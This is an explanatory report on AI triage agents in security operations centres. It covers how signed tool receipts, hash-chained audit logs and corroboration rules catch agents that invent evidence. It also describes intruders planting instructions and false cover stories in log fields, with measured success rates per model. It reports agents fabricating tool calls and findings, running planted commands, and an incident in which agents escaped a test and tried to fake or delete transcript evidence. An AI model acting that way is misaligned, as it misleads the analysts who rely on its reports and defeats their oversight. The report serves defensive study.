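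The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. They tell the model to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try different searches when the first ones find little. They also state that the alert may be the only evidence of a scan, so a lack of related events doesn't mean the scan is harmless. This advice suits the test unusually well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

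The mix of alerts makes the test easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have written that script without seeing the answers, and it would fail on a website where ordinary visitors trigger the same errors. But an agent could do well in this test by escalating web errors more readily, without gathering better evidence.

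The sample contained few alerts from later stages of an attack. Only two concerned privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more control over a machine, and AIDA missed one of them. It also missed all three alerts about service scanning. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, so it remains unclear how well AIDA handles the alerts that matter most.

Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. With the same instructions, it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 and raised two false alarms. It missed one because the Strategist searched too narrowly, for a web path that the intruder had requested only once during a long scan, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had only this evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. The comparison with the other five methods covers only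 the first scenario, and both scenarios come from the same family of datasets.

Newer models may need less help. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts when it ran the full procedure. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were much better at incident analysis than earlier models. But its triage tasks give the model the network recording to examine, whereas an ALERT-BENCH agent has to decide what to look for.

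AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with $0.016 for the cheapest method. At the supercomputing centre's volume of 25,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $2,700 a day. The Strategist alone used less than a fifth of the full procedure's tokens, so a SOC could reserve the full procedure for alerts that are difficult for the Strategist.

AIDA's final decision also has no "uncertain" option. Three of its seven misses were alerts whose log lines were identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number. When the surrounding records don't show whether such an alert is harmless, the agent should be able to report that and escalate.

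### What a checkable negative finding should list

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether an agent looks in the right places before it reports that something didn't happen. The agent answers questions about a simulated company, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. For each question, the test specifies where the evidence should be if it exists, and software checks whether the agent looked there.

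In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded that nobody had created a certain page on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the model had never opened it. Flynt gave the question and the answer to two other models, which rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85. One credited the agent with checking all the relevant activity that day, but neither model had the log of the agent's searches to verify this.

On 39 questions about whether something had happened, DeepSeek's answers scored 0.359 on average with search tools and 0.487 without any. The model may have treated incomplete searches as proof that the event hadn't happened. The result comes from one model in one artificial company, but it gives reason not to assume that access to the logs makes an agent's negative findings reliable.

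A negative finding therefore needs more than a pointer to an empty result. The table shows what the agent should hand over for claim 6.

| What to list | Example for claim 6 | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | No machine in the firewall logs except FIN-22 contacted the address in the 30 days before the alert. | The report claims more than the search covered. |
| Query | The full text, with every filter and the time zone | The query contains a misspelt address or the wrong field. |
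| Outcome | The search finished and returned no records. | The search timed out or stopped at a size limit. |
| Logs and machines covered | Firewall logs for all office machines, but not for laptops used at home | Some machines were outside the search. |
| Period available | The agent requested 30 days, and the store held all 30. | Older logs had expired. |
| Log volume | The number of firewall events each day, compared with a normal day | The firewall stopped sending logs for part of the period. |
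| Control search | The same query, without the filter that excludes FIN-22, returns R5, R6 and R7. | The query could not have found a contact even if one existed. |
| Remaining gaps | Nobody has checked the laptops used at home. | The analyst mistakes a partial search for a complete one. |

The control search takes little effort and catches several mistakes. FIN-22 contacted the address three times, so a query for that address across all machines should return those three connections. If it returns nothing, the query or the log is faulty, and R8 is worthless as evidence. The control can't reveal a gap that affects only other machines, so the agent also needs to report coverage and log volume.

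The agent's software should fill in as much of this list as possible, because a model could invent the entries. A signed record of each tool call would let others confirm that the search ran. Flynt's software can also draft a list of the searches that a type of alert requires by monitoring an agent's work, but a person has to review the draft because it omits any place the agent didn't look.

An agent should be able to close an alert despite some gaps in the evidence. If FIN-22's script had come from the company's software-installation tool, a record of the scheduled update, with a matching script and time, could justify closing the alert even without the logs from home laptops. If the agent has no such explanation and a remaining gap could hide an attack, it should escalate the alert and name the gap.

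Keeping the query also lets the SOC correct a dismissal later. If the same address turns up in another investigation the following week, an analyst can rerun the search on the newer logs and reopen the alert.

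## How can a system stop an agent from inventing evidence?

The subdomain that the university's agent invented didn't appear in any tool result, so a program that compared the draft with the results could have caught it before an analyst read the draft. Such a program needs a copy of the results that the model can't alter. The main design rule is therefore that the software running the tools records what happened, and the model can only refer to that record.

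AIDA's ledger follows this rule. So does APTInvestBench, whose software accepts only pointers to records that the agent's searches returned. This stops an agent from citing a record that doesn't exist, but the agent can still misreport what a real record contains. Detecting such misreporting requires a more detailed log of each tool call.

### What a tool receipt contains

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the software writes a signed receipt for every tool call. It stores the receipt and gives the model the receipt's identifier along with the tool's result. The model must then cite the receipt that supports each factual claim in its answer. The table shows what a receipt might contain for the search that found FIN-22's network connections.

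| Field | Example | Use in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Finds the receipt that a claim cites |
| Tool name | SIEM search | Confirms which tool ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the query for connections from FIN-22 | Confirms that a stored copy of the query is the one that ran |
| Output hash | Hash of the complete search result | Reveals any later change to the stored result |
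| Result count | 3 | Allows a comparison with numbers in the report |
| Facts | Times and addresses of the three connections | Allows a comparison with details in the report |
| Time and duration | 09:26:10, 150 milliseconds | Places the search within the investigation |
| Signature | A code computed from the receipt and a secret key | Reveals a forged or altered receipt |

The software keeps the secret key and never shows it to the model. The model can write text that looks like a receipt, but it can't compute a matching signature or add an entry to the store. If claim 6 cited a search that never ran, the checker would find no receipt under the cited identifier and flag the claim.

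Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count from "3" to "0" without breaking the signature. A reviewer could still catch the change by recounting the stored result, since the signature covers that result's hash, but signing every field would be simpler.

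The software also has to store the query itself, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a query was sensible. Zhao finds a similar gap in a draft internet standard for authorising agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email.

### How much invented evidence do receipts catch?

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed agent responses in four languages. Two thirds contained an error that Basu had inserted, with 200 examples of each error type.

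| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong detail from a tool result | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct finding | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught only 45% of the errors and raised false alarms on 12% of correct responses.

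The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. It also describes the lookup of a missing receipt as deterministic, yet NabaOS missed about one in 17 invented tool calls, and Basu doesn't explain why. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

Part of the check depends on the model labelling each claim as, for example, a direct finding or an inference. Claude models followed this format about 92% of the time. A model that labelled every inference as a direct finding would weaken that part of the check, but the lookup for missing receipts would still work.

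*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested a related system on live agents. A program sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. It records separately whether the call ran and whether it succeeded, so a rejected request looks different from a search that failed halfway. The program classified all 40 test calls correctly.

A second component checks whether each action the agent says it completed has a receipt. This check was much less reliable. In 60 live replies from two open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 30B, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also wrongly flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. Seven of the false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. The other six involved tool names that the component didn't recognise. On 250 prepared cases, it had been right 93.2% of the time.

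This component also covers only claims that the agent changed something, such as isolating a workstation, so it would probably let through claim 6, which reports a search. A SOC can avoid much of the guesswork by requiring the agent to cite an identifier for every claim, as NabaOS does.

### Binding a claim to its source

A report can cite a real, unaltered record that belongs to a different investigation. If a SOC investigates FIN-22 on Tuesday and again on Thursday, both runs may contain a record called R6, and someone could attach Thursday's R6 to Tuesday's report.

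Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such mix-ups by combining four things in one hash:

- the claim and its exact position in the agent's answer
- the source passage, with its document, character positions and exact wording
- the run, represented by a hash of every step up to the answer, in order
- the version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it.

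If anyone replaces one of these, the combined hash no longer matches. To test this, the researchers took valid receipts and swapped one part at a time, for example by changing the claim, moving the receipt to another run, or replacing the source with another version. The checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. The five substitutions it missed were each of a different type.

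The combined hash caught 99.2% of the cases where a claim had been swapped. Storing citations and a log side by side caught 18.0%, and adding a shared run number raised that only to 22.7%. A run number identifies the investigation a receipt belongs to, but not the sentence in the report it supports.

The researchers also switched off the checker's seven checks one at a time. With each one off, the checker caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the substitutions that the missing check was meant to catch, so none of the seven was redundant. The researchers didn't test the checker on security logs, and they assumed that the software recording the run did so accurately.

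### Which claims can a program check?

Once a claim is bound to a record, the system still has to compare the two. Sanayei and colleagues built a checker that splits this work between a program and a model judge. In a security investigation, the split would look roughly like this.

| Kind of claim | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| A tool ran, with a given outcome | The mail log search finished without an error. | Program |
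| A tool never ran | The agent never called the tool that isolates machines. | Program |
| The order of two steps | The agent searched the mail log before the firewall log. | Program |
| A stored value | R3 names the spreadsheet application as the parent program. | Program |
| The meaning of a record | The script's commands would download another program. | Model judge |
| A cause | The script ran because the user opened the invoice. | Model judge |
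| A generalisation | FIN-22 always contacts the address at five-minute intervals. | Model judge |

A mechanical check is enough only if the claim states exactly the fact that the check tests. "A spreadsheet application launched the script, so the invoice was malicious" would go to the judge because its second half goes beyond that fact. The judge is instructed to reject added facts, unsupported causes and words such as "always" that the source can't support. For larger batches of claims, another model call checks whether the evidence for an "all" or "none" claim covers the whole set.

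Sanayei and colleagues measured what each kind of check contributed, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main score, F1, combines missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Removing the model judge lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut the cost by about a third. Also sending the exact claims to the judge made no measurable difference, but such claims were rare in the test.

A strong model can therefore compare two values about as well as a program can. The program still has two advantages for an evidence trail. A reviewer can repeat its check and get the same answer, and it doesn't follow instructions that an intruder hides in a planted record. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway their model judge can mislead it.

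Their judge also receives at most 12,000 characters of any source, taken from the beginning and the end. If a search returns thousands of log lines, the decisive line could be in the omitted middle. A SOC should therefore give the judge the cited records rather than the whole search result.

Simple rules can do some of the judge's work. Hu and colleagues wrote a filter that requires a claim to share enough words with its source and checks that every number, name and date in the claim also appears in the source. It also rejects contradictory pairs such as "before" and "after". On 384 human-labelled claims, the filter accepted 7.3% of the unsupported ones and a model judge accepted 12.0%. The filter rejected slightly more of the supported claims (14.6% against 11.5%), but it took 0.23 milliseconds per claim, compared with 0.73 seconds for the judge.

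### One claim from start to finish

Claim 5 in the FIN-22 report is that the workstation contacted the outside address again at 09:19 and 09:24. A system that combined these methods would handle it as follows:

1. The model requests a search for network connections from FIN-22. The software runs the search and stores the query and the complete result before the model reads anything.
2. The software labels the three connections R5, R6 and R7 and signs a receipt for the search.
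3. The model reads the records and writes claim 5, with pointers to R6 and R7.
4. The software looks up both records, verifies the receipt's signature and recomputes the hash of the stored result.
5. A program compares the machine, address and times in the claim with the fields in R6 and R7. If the model had written 09:29, the program would reject the claim and return it with the reason.
6. The software binds the accepted claim, at its position in the report, to the two records, the run and the version of the logs.

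The agent might also try to add that the five-minute gaps show malware waiting for instructions. No log field contains that, so the software sends the statement to the judge along with R5, R6 and R7. The judge should reject it, because a program checking for updates could produce the same three connections. The agent can then present malware as a possibility.

A reviewer can repeat steps 4 and 5 months later without the model.

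### What a valid receipt leaves open

A valid receipt shows that a query ran and what it returned. If the agent had searched for connections from FIN-12 by mistake, the receipt would still be valid. The comparison in step 5 would catch the mistake if the agent cited the wrong machine's records, but an empty result contains no machine name to compare, so the checker also has to compare the query with the claim.

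A valid receipt is also a very poor sign that a claim is supported. Hu and colleagues tested this on 384 labelled claims by accepting every claim that had a valid receipt. This rule would have let through 94% of the claims that people had judged unsupported.

The record itself may be false. Responses that NabaOS marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and Basu attributes most of the remaining errors to wrong data from the tools. Such errors could be much more common in a SOC, where an intruder may have written some of the records. Maxwell notes that a tool server that falsifies its results still gets a valid receipt.

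Basu also says plainly that NabaOS doesn't check whether an agent's reasoning from the records is valid.

Receipts may also be missing. Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record, such as the SIEM's query log, in both directions. A receipt with no matching entry in the SIEM's log suggests that the search was invented, while an entry with no receipt suggests that someone left the search out of the trail, perhaps because the results contradicted the verdict.

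### Keeping the log intact

A signature protects a single receipt, but someone could still delete it. Hash-chained logs expose deletions because each entry includes the hash of the previous one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that replays such a log from a fixed starting value, recomputes every hash and reports the first mismatch. If someone removed the receipt for the FIN-22 connection search, the hash stored in the next entry would no longer match the entry before it.

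Someone who controls the entire log can still rewrite every later entry, so here too someone else should hold a copy of the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and lets operators copy out only the latest hash, since it depends on every earlier entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash-chained log with outside copies on synthetic agent activity. The log detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. The researchers consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two organisations that agree on whom to trust can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. A public blockchain makes sense mainly when they can't agree, and it would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events. A company that outsources its SOC might want a timestamping service or shared log, since the contractor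 would otherwise keep the only record of its own work.

These guarantees cover only entries written before an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. After that, the intruder can write false entries that fit the chain. Sending the latest hash elsewhere more often reduces how much of the earlier history the intruder can rewrite.

### Who should hold the signing key?

Agents may try to tamper with the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a limited number of successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. A signing key therefore offers little protection if the agent can run code that reads it.

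NabaOS leaves the signing key with the software that runs the agent. It signs receipts with an HMAC, which uses the same key for signing and checking, so an auditor who could verify receipts could also forge them. Maxwell's program signs with one key and lets anyone check the signature with another. The signing key stays in a separate process, which needs its own user account or container if untrusted code runs on the same computer. The agent must also be unable to bypass the program, for example through direct access to a command line.

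Both arrangements leave the key with whoever operates the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service that handles a request should sign the receipt, because it received the request directly and doesn't depend on the agent's operator. In a SOC, the SIEM would sign each search result. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, but service providers have to agree to issue them, and the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero. An agent that made no request would also leave no receipt.

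Until SIEMs sign their results, the best option for most SOCs is probably a separate signing process combined with regular comparisons against the SIEM's query log. The signing process can still receive false information. Brömme warns that compromised logging software could suppress the real event and submit a harmless substitute. The comparison with the SIEM's log gives the SOC a chance of noticing this.

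### Storage and retention

Receipts take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes and 48 millionths of a second per event. If an agent made five tool calls for each of the supercomputing centre's 25,000 daily alerts, the log would grow by about 64 megabytes a day. The search results would take up far more space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping full content in a separate store and putting only identifiers, hashes and labels in the log.

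The same paper finds that model-based checks take much more time than logging. With eight claims per report, the centre would have 200,000 claims to check each day. At the speeds Hu and colleagues measured, a model judge would need about 40 hours of processing time to check them, while the rule-based filter would need 46 seconds. A SOC could run many judges in parallel, but it would save a lot of processing time by sending them only the claims that a program can't settle.

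To limit who can read the personal data in these logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key. The company can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

If the SOC later has to delete that content, removing the whole entry would break the hash chain. To avoid this, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after the retention period, keeps the entry and its hashes, and logs the erasure. A reviewer can still confirm that the agent searched for FIN-22's connections at 09:26, but can no longer check whether R6 and R7 support claim 5.

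## Can an intruder plant records that mislead the agent?

A receipt can show that the mail log contained R4, the entry for the invoice. But the sender chose the attached file's name, and R4 repeats it exactly. Telemetry contains a lot of text that an intruder can choose this way, so an agent can cite genuine, unaltered records and still report what the intruder wanted the SOC to believe.

### Who writes the log?

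A web server logs the page each visitor requests and the browser description sent with the request, both of which the visitor controls. A failed sign-in can log the attempted username, which can be any text the visitor types. With most AI systems, an attacker has to place misleading text in a document and hope that the model reads it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs remove this difficulty, because the request that carries the attack can also carry the text. The intruder doesn't need a password or access to the SIEM.

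Cloud services have the same problem, because they log file names and other details exactly as customers' programs supply them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) therefore separates the fields that the provider fills in from those that the client supplies. The FIN-22 records could be divided in a similar way:

| Record | Field | Who determines what it says |
|---|---|---|
| R4 (mail log) | Arrival time | The company's mail server |
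| R4 (mail log) | Attachment name | The sender |
| R2 (start of the script) | Start time | Monitoring software on FIN-22 |
| R2 (start of the script) | Text of the command | Whoever launched the script |
| R5 (firewall log) | Destination address | The company's firewall |

The intruder also chose the address in R5, but only by connecting to it. The firewall logged where the traffic went, so the intruder couldn't contact one address and have the log show another. The text of the command in R2, however, can include a description of the script that has nothing to do with what the script does. The start time is reliable only until the intruder gains administrator rights on FIN-22 and can tamper with the monitoring software.

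R2 and R4 pass the tests of existence, integrity and binding. The trust test has to go field by field.

### Instructions and false facts

An intruder can plant instructions for the agent, such as to treat the alert as harmless. This is prompt injection, and it works only if the model obeys. An analyst who found such instructions in a log would take them as a sign of an attack. An intruder can also plant false statements about the incident, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance, and these can fool an analyst as well as a model.

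*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to text that suspects leave on their devices in case the police seize them. One sentence can belong to both kinds. If it says that somebody has already cleared a file, an examiner will see a claim to verify, but a model may take it as an order to leave the file out. Defences against prompt injection mostly look for instructions, so a plain false statement gives them little to detect.

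The intruder may benefit even if the agent doesn't close the alert. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, also lists sending the agent after a decoy, preventing it from reaching any conclusion, and turning its tools against the company. Some intruders plant traces to blame another group.

### The study of 48 conditions

Pandey and Bhujang published the most detailed measurements in May 2026. They generated logs of common attacks, planted text in one field of each malicious entry, and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They tested every combination of four classes of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs each.

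The table shows how often the text succeeded, first with no defence and then with the defence that worked best on average. That defence was to tell the model that log fields were untrusted and to restrict its output to fixed choices.

| Class of planted text | Labelling the log | Summarising it | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to disregard earlier instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
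| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of the log's structure or an analyst's notes | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

In the labelling task, success meant that the model called an attack benign. In the summaries, success was usually harder to spot because the model omitted the attack or played it down without explicitly calling it benign. Pandey and Bhujang warn that software that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of these cases.

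The attacks' average success rate across all classes and tasks fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. Both figures understate the danger because two of the four classes rarely or never worked, and an intruder would choose one of the others. The defence that worked best on average was not the best against false authority. Marking the fields as untrusted cut its success rate in the labelling task from 68% to 15%, but the rate was 33% when the researchers also restricted the answers.

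The study covers one small model that SOCs have little reason to use today, and such results go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from GPT-4o-mini.

### Do newer models resist?

Newer models resist commands planted in logs fairly well, though not always. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and could run commands to fix them. The logs contained planted commands, many presented as routine repair steps. In April 2026, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of 160 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told to report their findings without running any fixes, every model except Llama ran the command in less than 2% of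 trials. Llama still ran it in 30%.

Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from running a dangerous command. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 128 of the 160 trials but ran a dangerous command, either the planted one or one of its own, in 25 trials. Commercial filters helped little. Google's missed all 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

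Agents that only read logs can't run a planted command, but they can still reach the wrong verdict. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in November with Gemini 4, a current model, on a simulated network based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Planted orders didn't cause Gemini 4 to close any cases.

False cover stories worked better. Canale had another model write them into fields that an intruder controls, check whether the agent closed the alert, and try again. Without any planted text, Gemini 4 had already closed four of the 28 attack cases. With cover stories, it closed 17% of the remaining 24, or about four, on the first attempt and no more in three further attempts. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a cheaper model, closed 22% of its remaining cases after one attempt and 56% within eight.

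Canale also tried a fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. This reduced the attacker's success rate to 8% against Gemini 4 and 30% against flash-lite. There were too few cases for the exact percentages to be reliable, but cover stories clearly worked more often than orders.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on several SOC tasks, with 64 poisoned cases per task. The models gave the wrong severity in 27% to 56% of the poisoned triage cases. The paper calls this "attack success", but the figure includes cases that a model would have got wrong anyway. A better measure of the harm is the share of cases that a model got right on the clean evidence and wrong on the poisoned version, which was 19% to 25%. Summaries failed in 8% to 23% of poisoned cases, so summarization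 was not the weakest task here, though the scoring differs from Pandey and Bhujang's.

A model can be strong against one kind of deception and weak against another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested three models on tasks that didn't involve security logs. In a simulated review of research papers, forged claims of authority succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47 of 60 attempts, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when the models had to keep a secret, Opus failed 38 times out of 60, far more often than the other two. A SOC should therefore test the model it uses on its own kind of logs, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

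### Which false claims can an agent check?

In one of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a planted note that contradicted their labels. An examiner could have checked the note by opening the photographs, but the agent's tools returned every file as text. The agent, which ran on the small model gemma-4-12b, accepted the note and reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures. When the researchers added a tool for viewing images, the same model reported that the note contradicted the photographs. This remedy worked on one of the two models they tried.

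In other cases the model receives text that the examiner can't see. For example, white text on a white page is invisible to a person reading the document, but it is still in the extracted text that the model receives. Breitinger and colleagues call such differences a "perception gap". A SOC has a similar gap if its analysts see a shortened version of each record while the agent reads every field.

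In one of the other two demonstrations, the agent was led to write a false error report on the examiner's computer. In the other, it was led to contact an outside address, which could alert the suspect. The model identified that note as a possible attack but complied anyway. The paper reports single runs with small local models and gives no success rates. Larger models were misled by the planted text less often. Planted claims can also fail. Breitinger and colleagues cite work by Thornton in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change eight models' verdicts.

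An intruder can also plant false claims in the outside reference material that agents consult. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested whether agents relied on false write-ups about software vulnerabilities. These agents were trying to exploit the vulnerabilities, but a SOC agent might read the same write-ups to decide whether an attack could have worked. Whether an agent accepted a false claim depended mainly on where the agent could find evidence against the claim.

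| Where the contrary evidence was | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| In files the agent had, such as source code | Rejected the claim once they had examined the files |
| In the model's general knowledge | Varied, with newer models rejecting more claims |
| Only in how other software behaves when it runs | Accepted the claim, whichever model they used |

The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected the false claims about three well-known ones but accepted all seven claims about how the software behaved in recent ones, which its training data didn't cover. An earlier model had accepted the last claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about the software to reject it.

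Park and colleagues assigned these vulnerabilities to levels partly based on the results, so the three levels are more useful for describing the pattern than for predicting it. In some tests, they also removed correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. Even so, none of the agents tried the extra checks that could have exposed the unverified claims, such as identifying which exact version of the software was running.

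An instruction to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones was enough to cut acceptance from 100% to about zero in five cases where the agent could check source code or other local evidence. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious, but it can't help the agent find the right answer.

In the FIN-22 case, an agent that can query the update system could easily check a planted claim that the script belonged to a software update. A claim that the user meant to run the script would be harder to check, because no log records what the user intended.

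### Decoys that waste the investigation

An intruder can also mislead an agent by giving it something else to investigate. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) placed fake results, useless links and other decoys on web pages that agents had to break into as an exercise. Some decoys suggested what to do next and others were only false evidence, but none changed the real solution.

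Decoys affected the models very differently. Gemma-4 31B still solved nearly everything it had solved without decoys. GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two thirds of its successes when the decoys pointed it towards a false goal or a tempting dead end. Agents that still succeeded typically needed about 20 more turns.

Following a decoy did little harm if the agent soon gave up on it. DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed a decoy in 57% of its runs and solved 87% of those, compared with 85% of the rest. GPT-OSS 120B solved 28% of the runs in which it followed a decoy and 65% of the others. GPT-OSS 120B typically spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two models spent about four.

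These agents were attacking websites and had up to 200 turns, but a triage agent may have far fewer. The ReAct agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested could make only five searches per alert, so using two or three on a decoy might leave the real attack unexamined. An agent that uses up its searches without explaining the original alert should escalate it.

### Marking who could write each field

One defence is to label every field with who could have written it. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend limiting the length of client-supplied text, marking where it begins and ends, and telling the model to treat it as data. Their agent also groups events into sessions using only the fields the provider fills in, so an intruder can't confuse the grouping with an invented name. The prototype implements only the session grouping.

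In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking fields as untrusted worked well against false authority in the labelling task, but imitations of the log's structure still succeeded against 17% of labels and 75% of summaries. The marking is a weak safeguard if the model can ignore it, so the software should also act on it, for example by rejecting a benign verdict that rests entirely on fields an intruder could have written. A program can enforce that rule without understanding the text.

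Deleting suspicious text before the model reads it is risky because the text may be evidence. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares give the example of a string that a summary doesn't need but that contains the malicious address analysts need to block. Their defence removes instruction-like text before the model writes a summary, but keeps suspicious addresses, with their sources, when the task is to list them.

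With this defence, wrong severity ratings fell to between 5% and 13% of poisoned cases. Part of the improvement comes from fixed rules that override the model. One rule gives a high rating to an encoded script on a finance department's computer, which would apply to FIN-22. A cover story cannot change the rating such a rule gives, but the rules apply only to situations that somebody anticipated, and the researchers wrote them by hand for the kind of scenarios they tested.

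### Corroboration from a source the intruder doesn't control

The Bayes' rule calculation for empty searches also explains why a second source helps. Suppose half of a company's genuine maintenance scripts contain a comment saying that the work is approved, and half of intruders add the same comment. Because the comment is equally common in both cases, it shouldn't change the agent's estimate of the odds of an attack. Now suppose the agent checks the company's change-management system, which the intruder can't write to. If that system lists a matching job for 90% of genuine scripts and 1% of malicious ones, finding a match divides the odds of an attack by 90.

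The second source has to be independent of the first. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares' software blocks high-risk actions unless the agent cites at least two sources, but an intruder who controls FIN-22 could meet that requirement by writing to two logs on that machine. Multiple sources helped Park and colleagues' agents only when one of the sources was correct, and the researchers warn that an attacker could publish several false write-ups that agree. A SOC should therefore count how many separate parties could have written the evidence.

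Sometimes there may be no independent source left. *HunterAgent* (2026), a system for reconstructing attacks after intruders have tampered with the evidence, assumes that at least one separate source of telemetry survives outside the intruders' control. Missing logs were among the most common findings in Sophos' cases, which suggests that many companies couldn't count on having such a source.

Canale's results show how independent evidence can protect a SOC even when the model is fooled. In the complete detection system, other software first combined signals from different logs and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. An attacker with four rounds of feedback then tried to get Gemini 4 to close alerts from seven attacks. It succeeded in two, but all seven attacks stayed visible because each had also raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. The test covered only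 seven attacks, and a small model wrote the cover stories. In a later set of simulations with no such attacker, Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

### What evidence pointers can and can't do

Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite specific fields for any benign verdict. They didn't test the idea, but it would help a reviewer see what the verdict depends on. The agent in the rhinoceros case cited the planted note as its reason, so an examiner who read the answer could have opened the photographs and found the error. If the agent had reported only that there were no such pictures, the examiner would have had much less reason to look.

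A cited field can still be false. In Canale's basic triage tests, neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from its evidence, yet one wrongly closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and the other wrongly closed 31. Good citations can also make false information planted by an intruder more convincing. Manivannan and Alharthi could trace every statement in their agent's reports to an observed record, but they warn that readers who trust such reports may also trust the intruder's false details.

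The rule for benign verdicts should therefore require at least one cited field that supports a harmless explanation and couldn't have been written by the intruder. For FIN-22, a comment in the script wouldn't qualify, but a matching job in the update system would, as long as nobody could create one from FIN-22. If the agent can't find such a field, it should escalate.

This will send more harmless alerts to analysts. Canale's policy, a different restriction, kept the complete system from missing four attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day.

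Pointers and corroboration don't limit what a deceived agent can do to the company's systems. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) reports a demonstration in which instructions hidden in logs and alerts led agents to take unauthorised actions. The security advisers it quotes recommend that agents reading such data have read-only access and that a person approve any high-impact action. The university's agent already works this way, but a planted instruction could still lead it to give the analyst a false report.

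## Can an agent show who was behind an intrusion?

A SOC can isolate a workstation without knowing who attacked it, but a board member, an insurer or a government agency will eventually ask who did it. An agent will usually name an attacker if asked. Some intruders, however, plant records to hide an attack, and others do so to get someone else blamed for it.

With only a company's own logs, an agent can often show that two intrusions are connected, and sometimes that an intrusion resembles the work of a known group, but it can almost never show that a government ordered an intrusion.

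### From linked activity to a state

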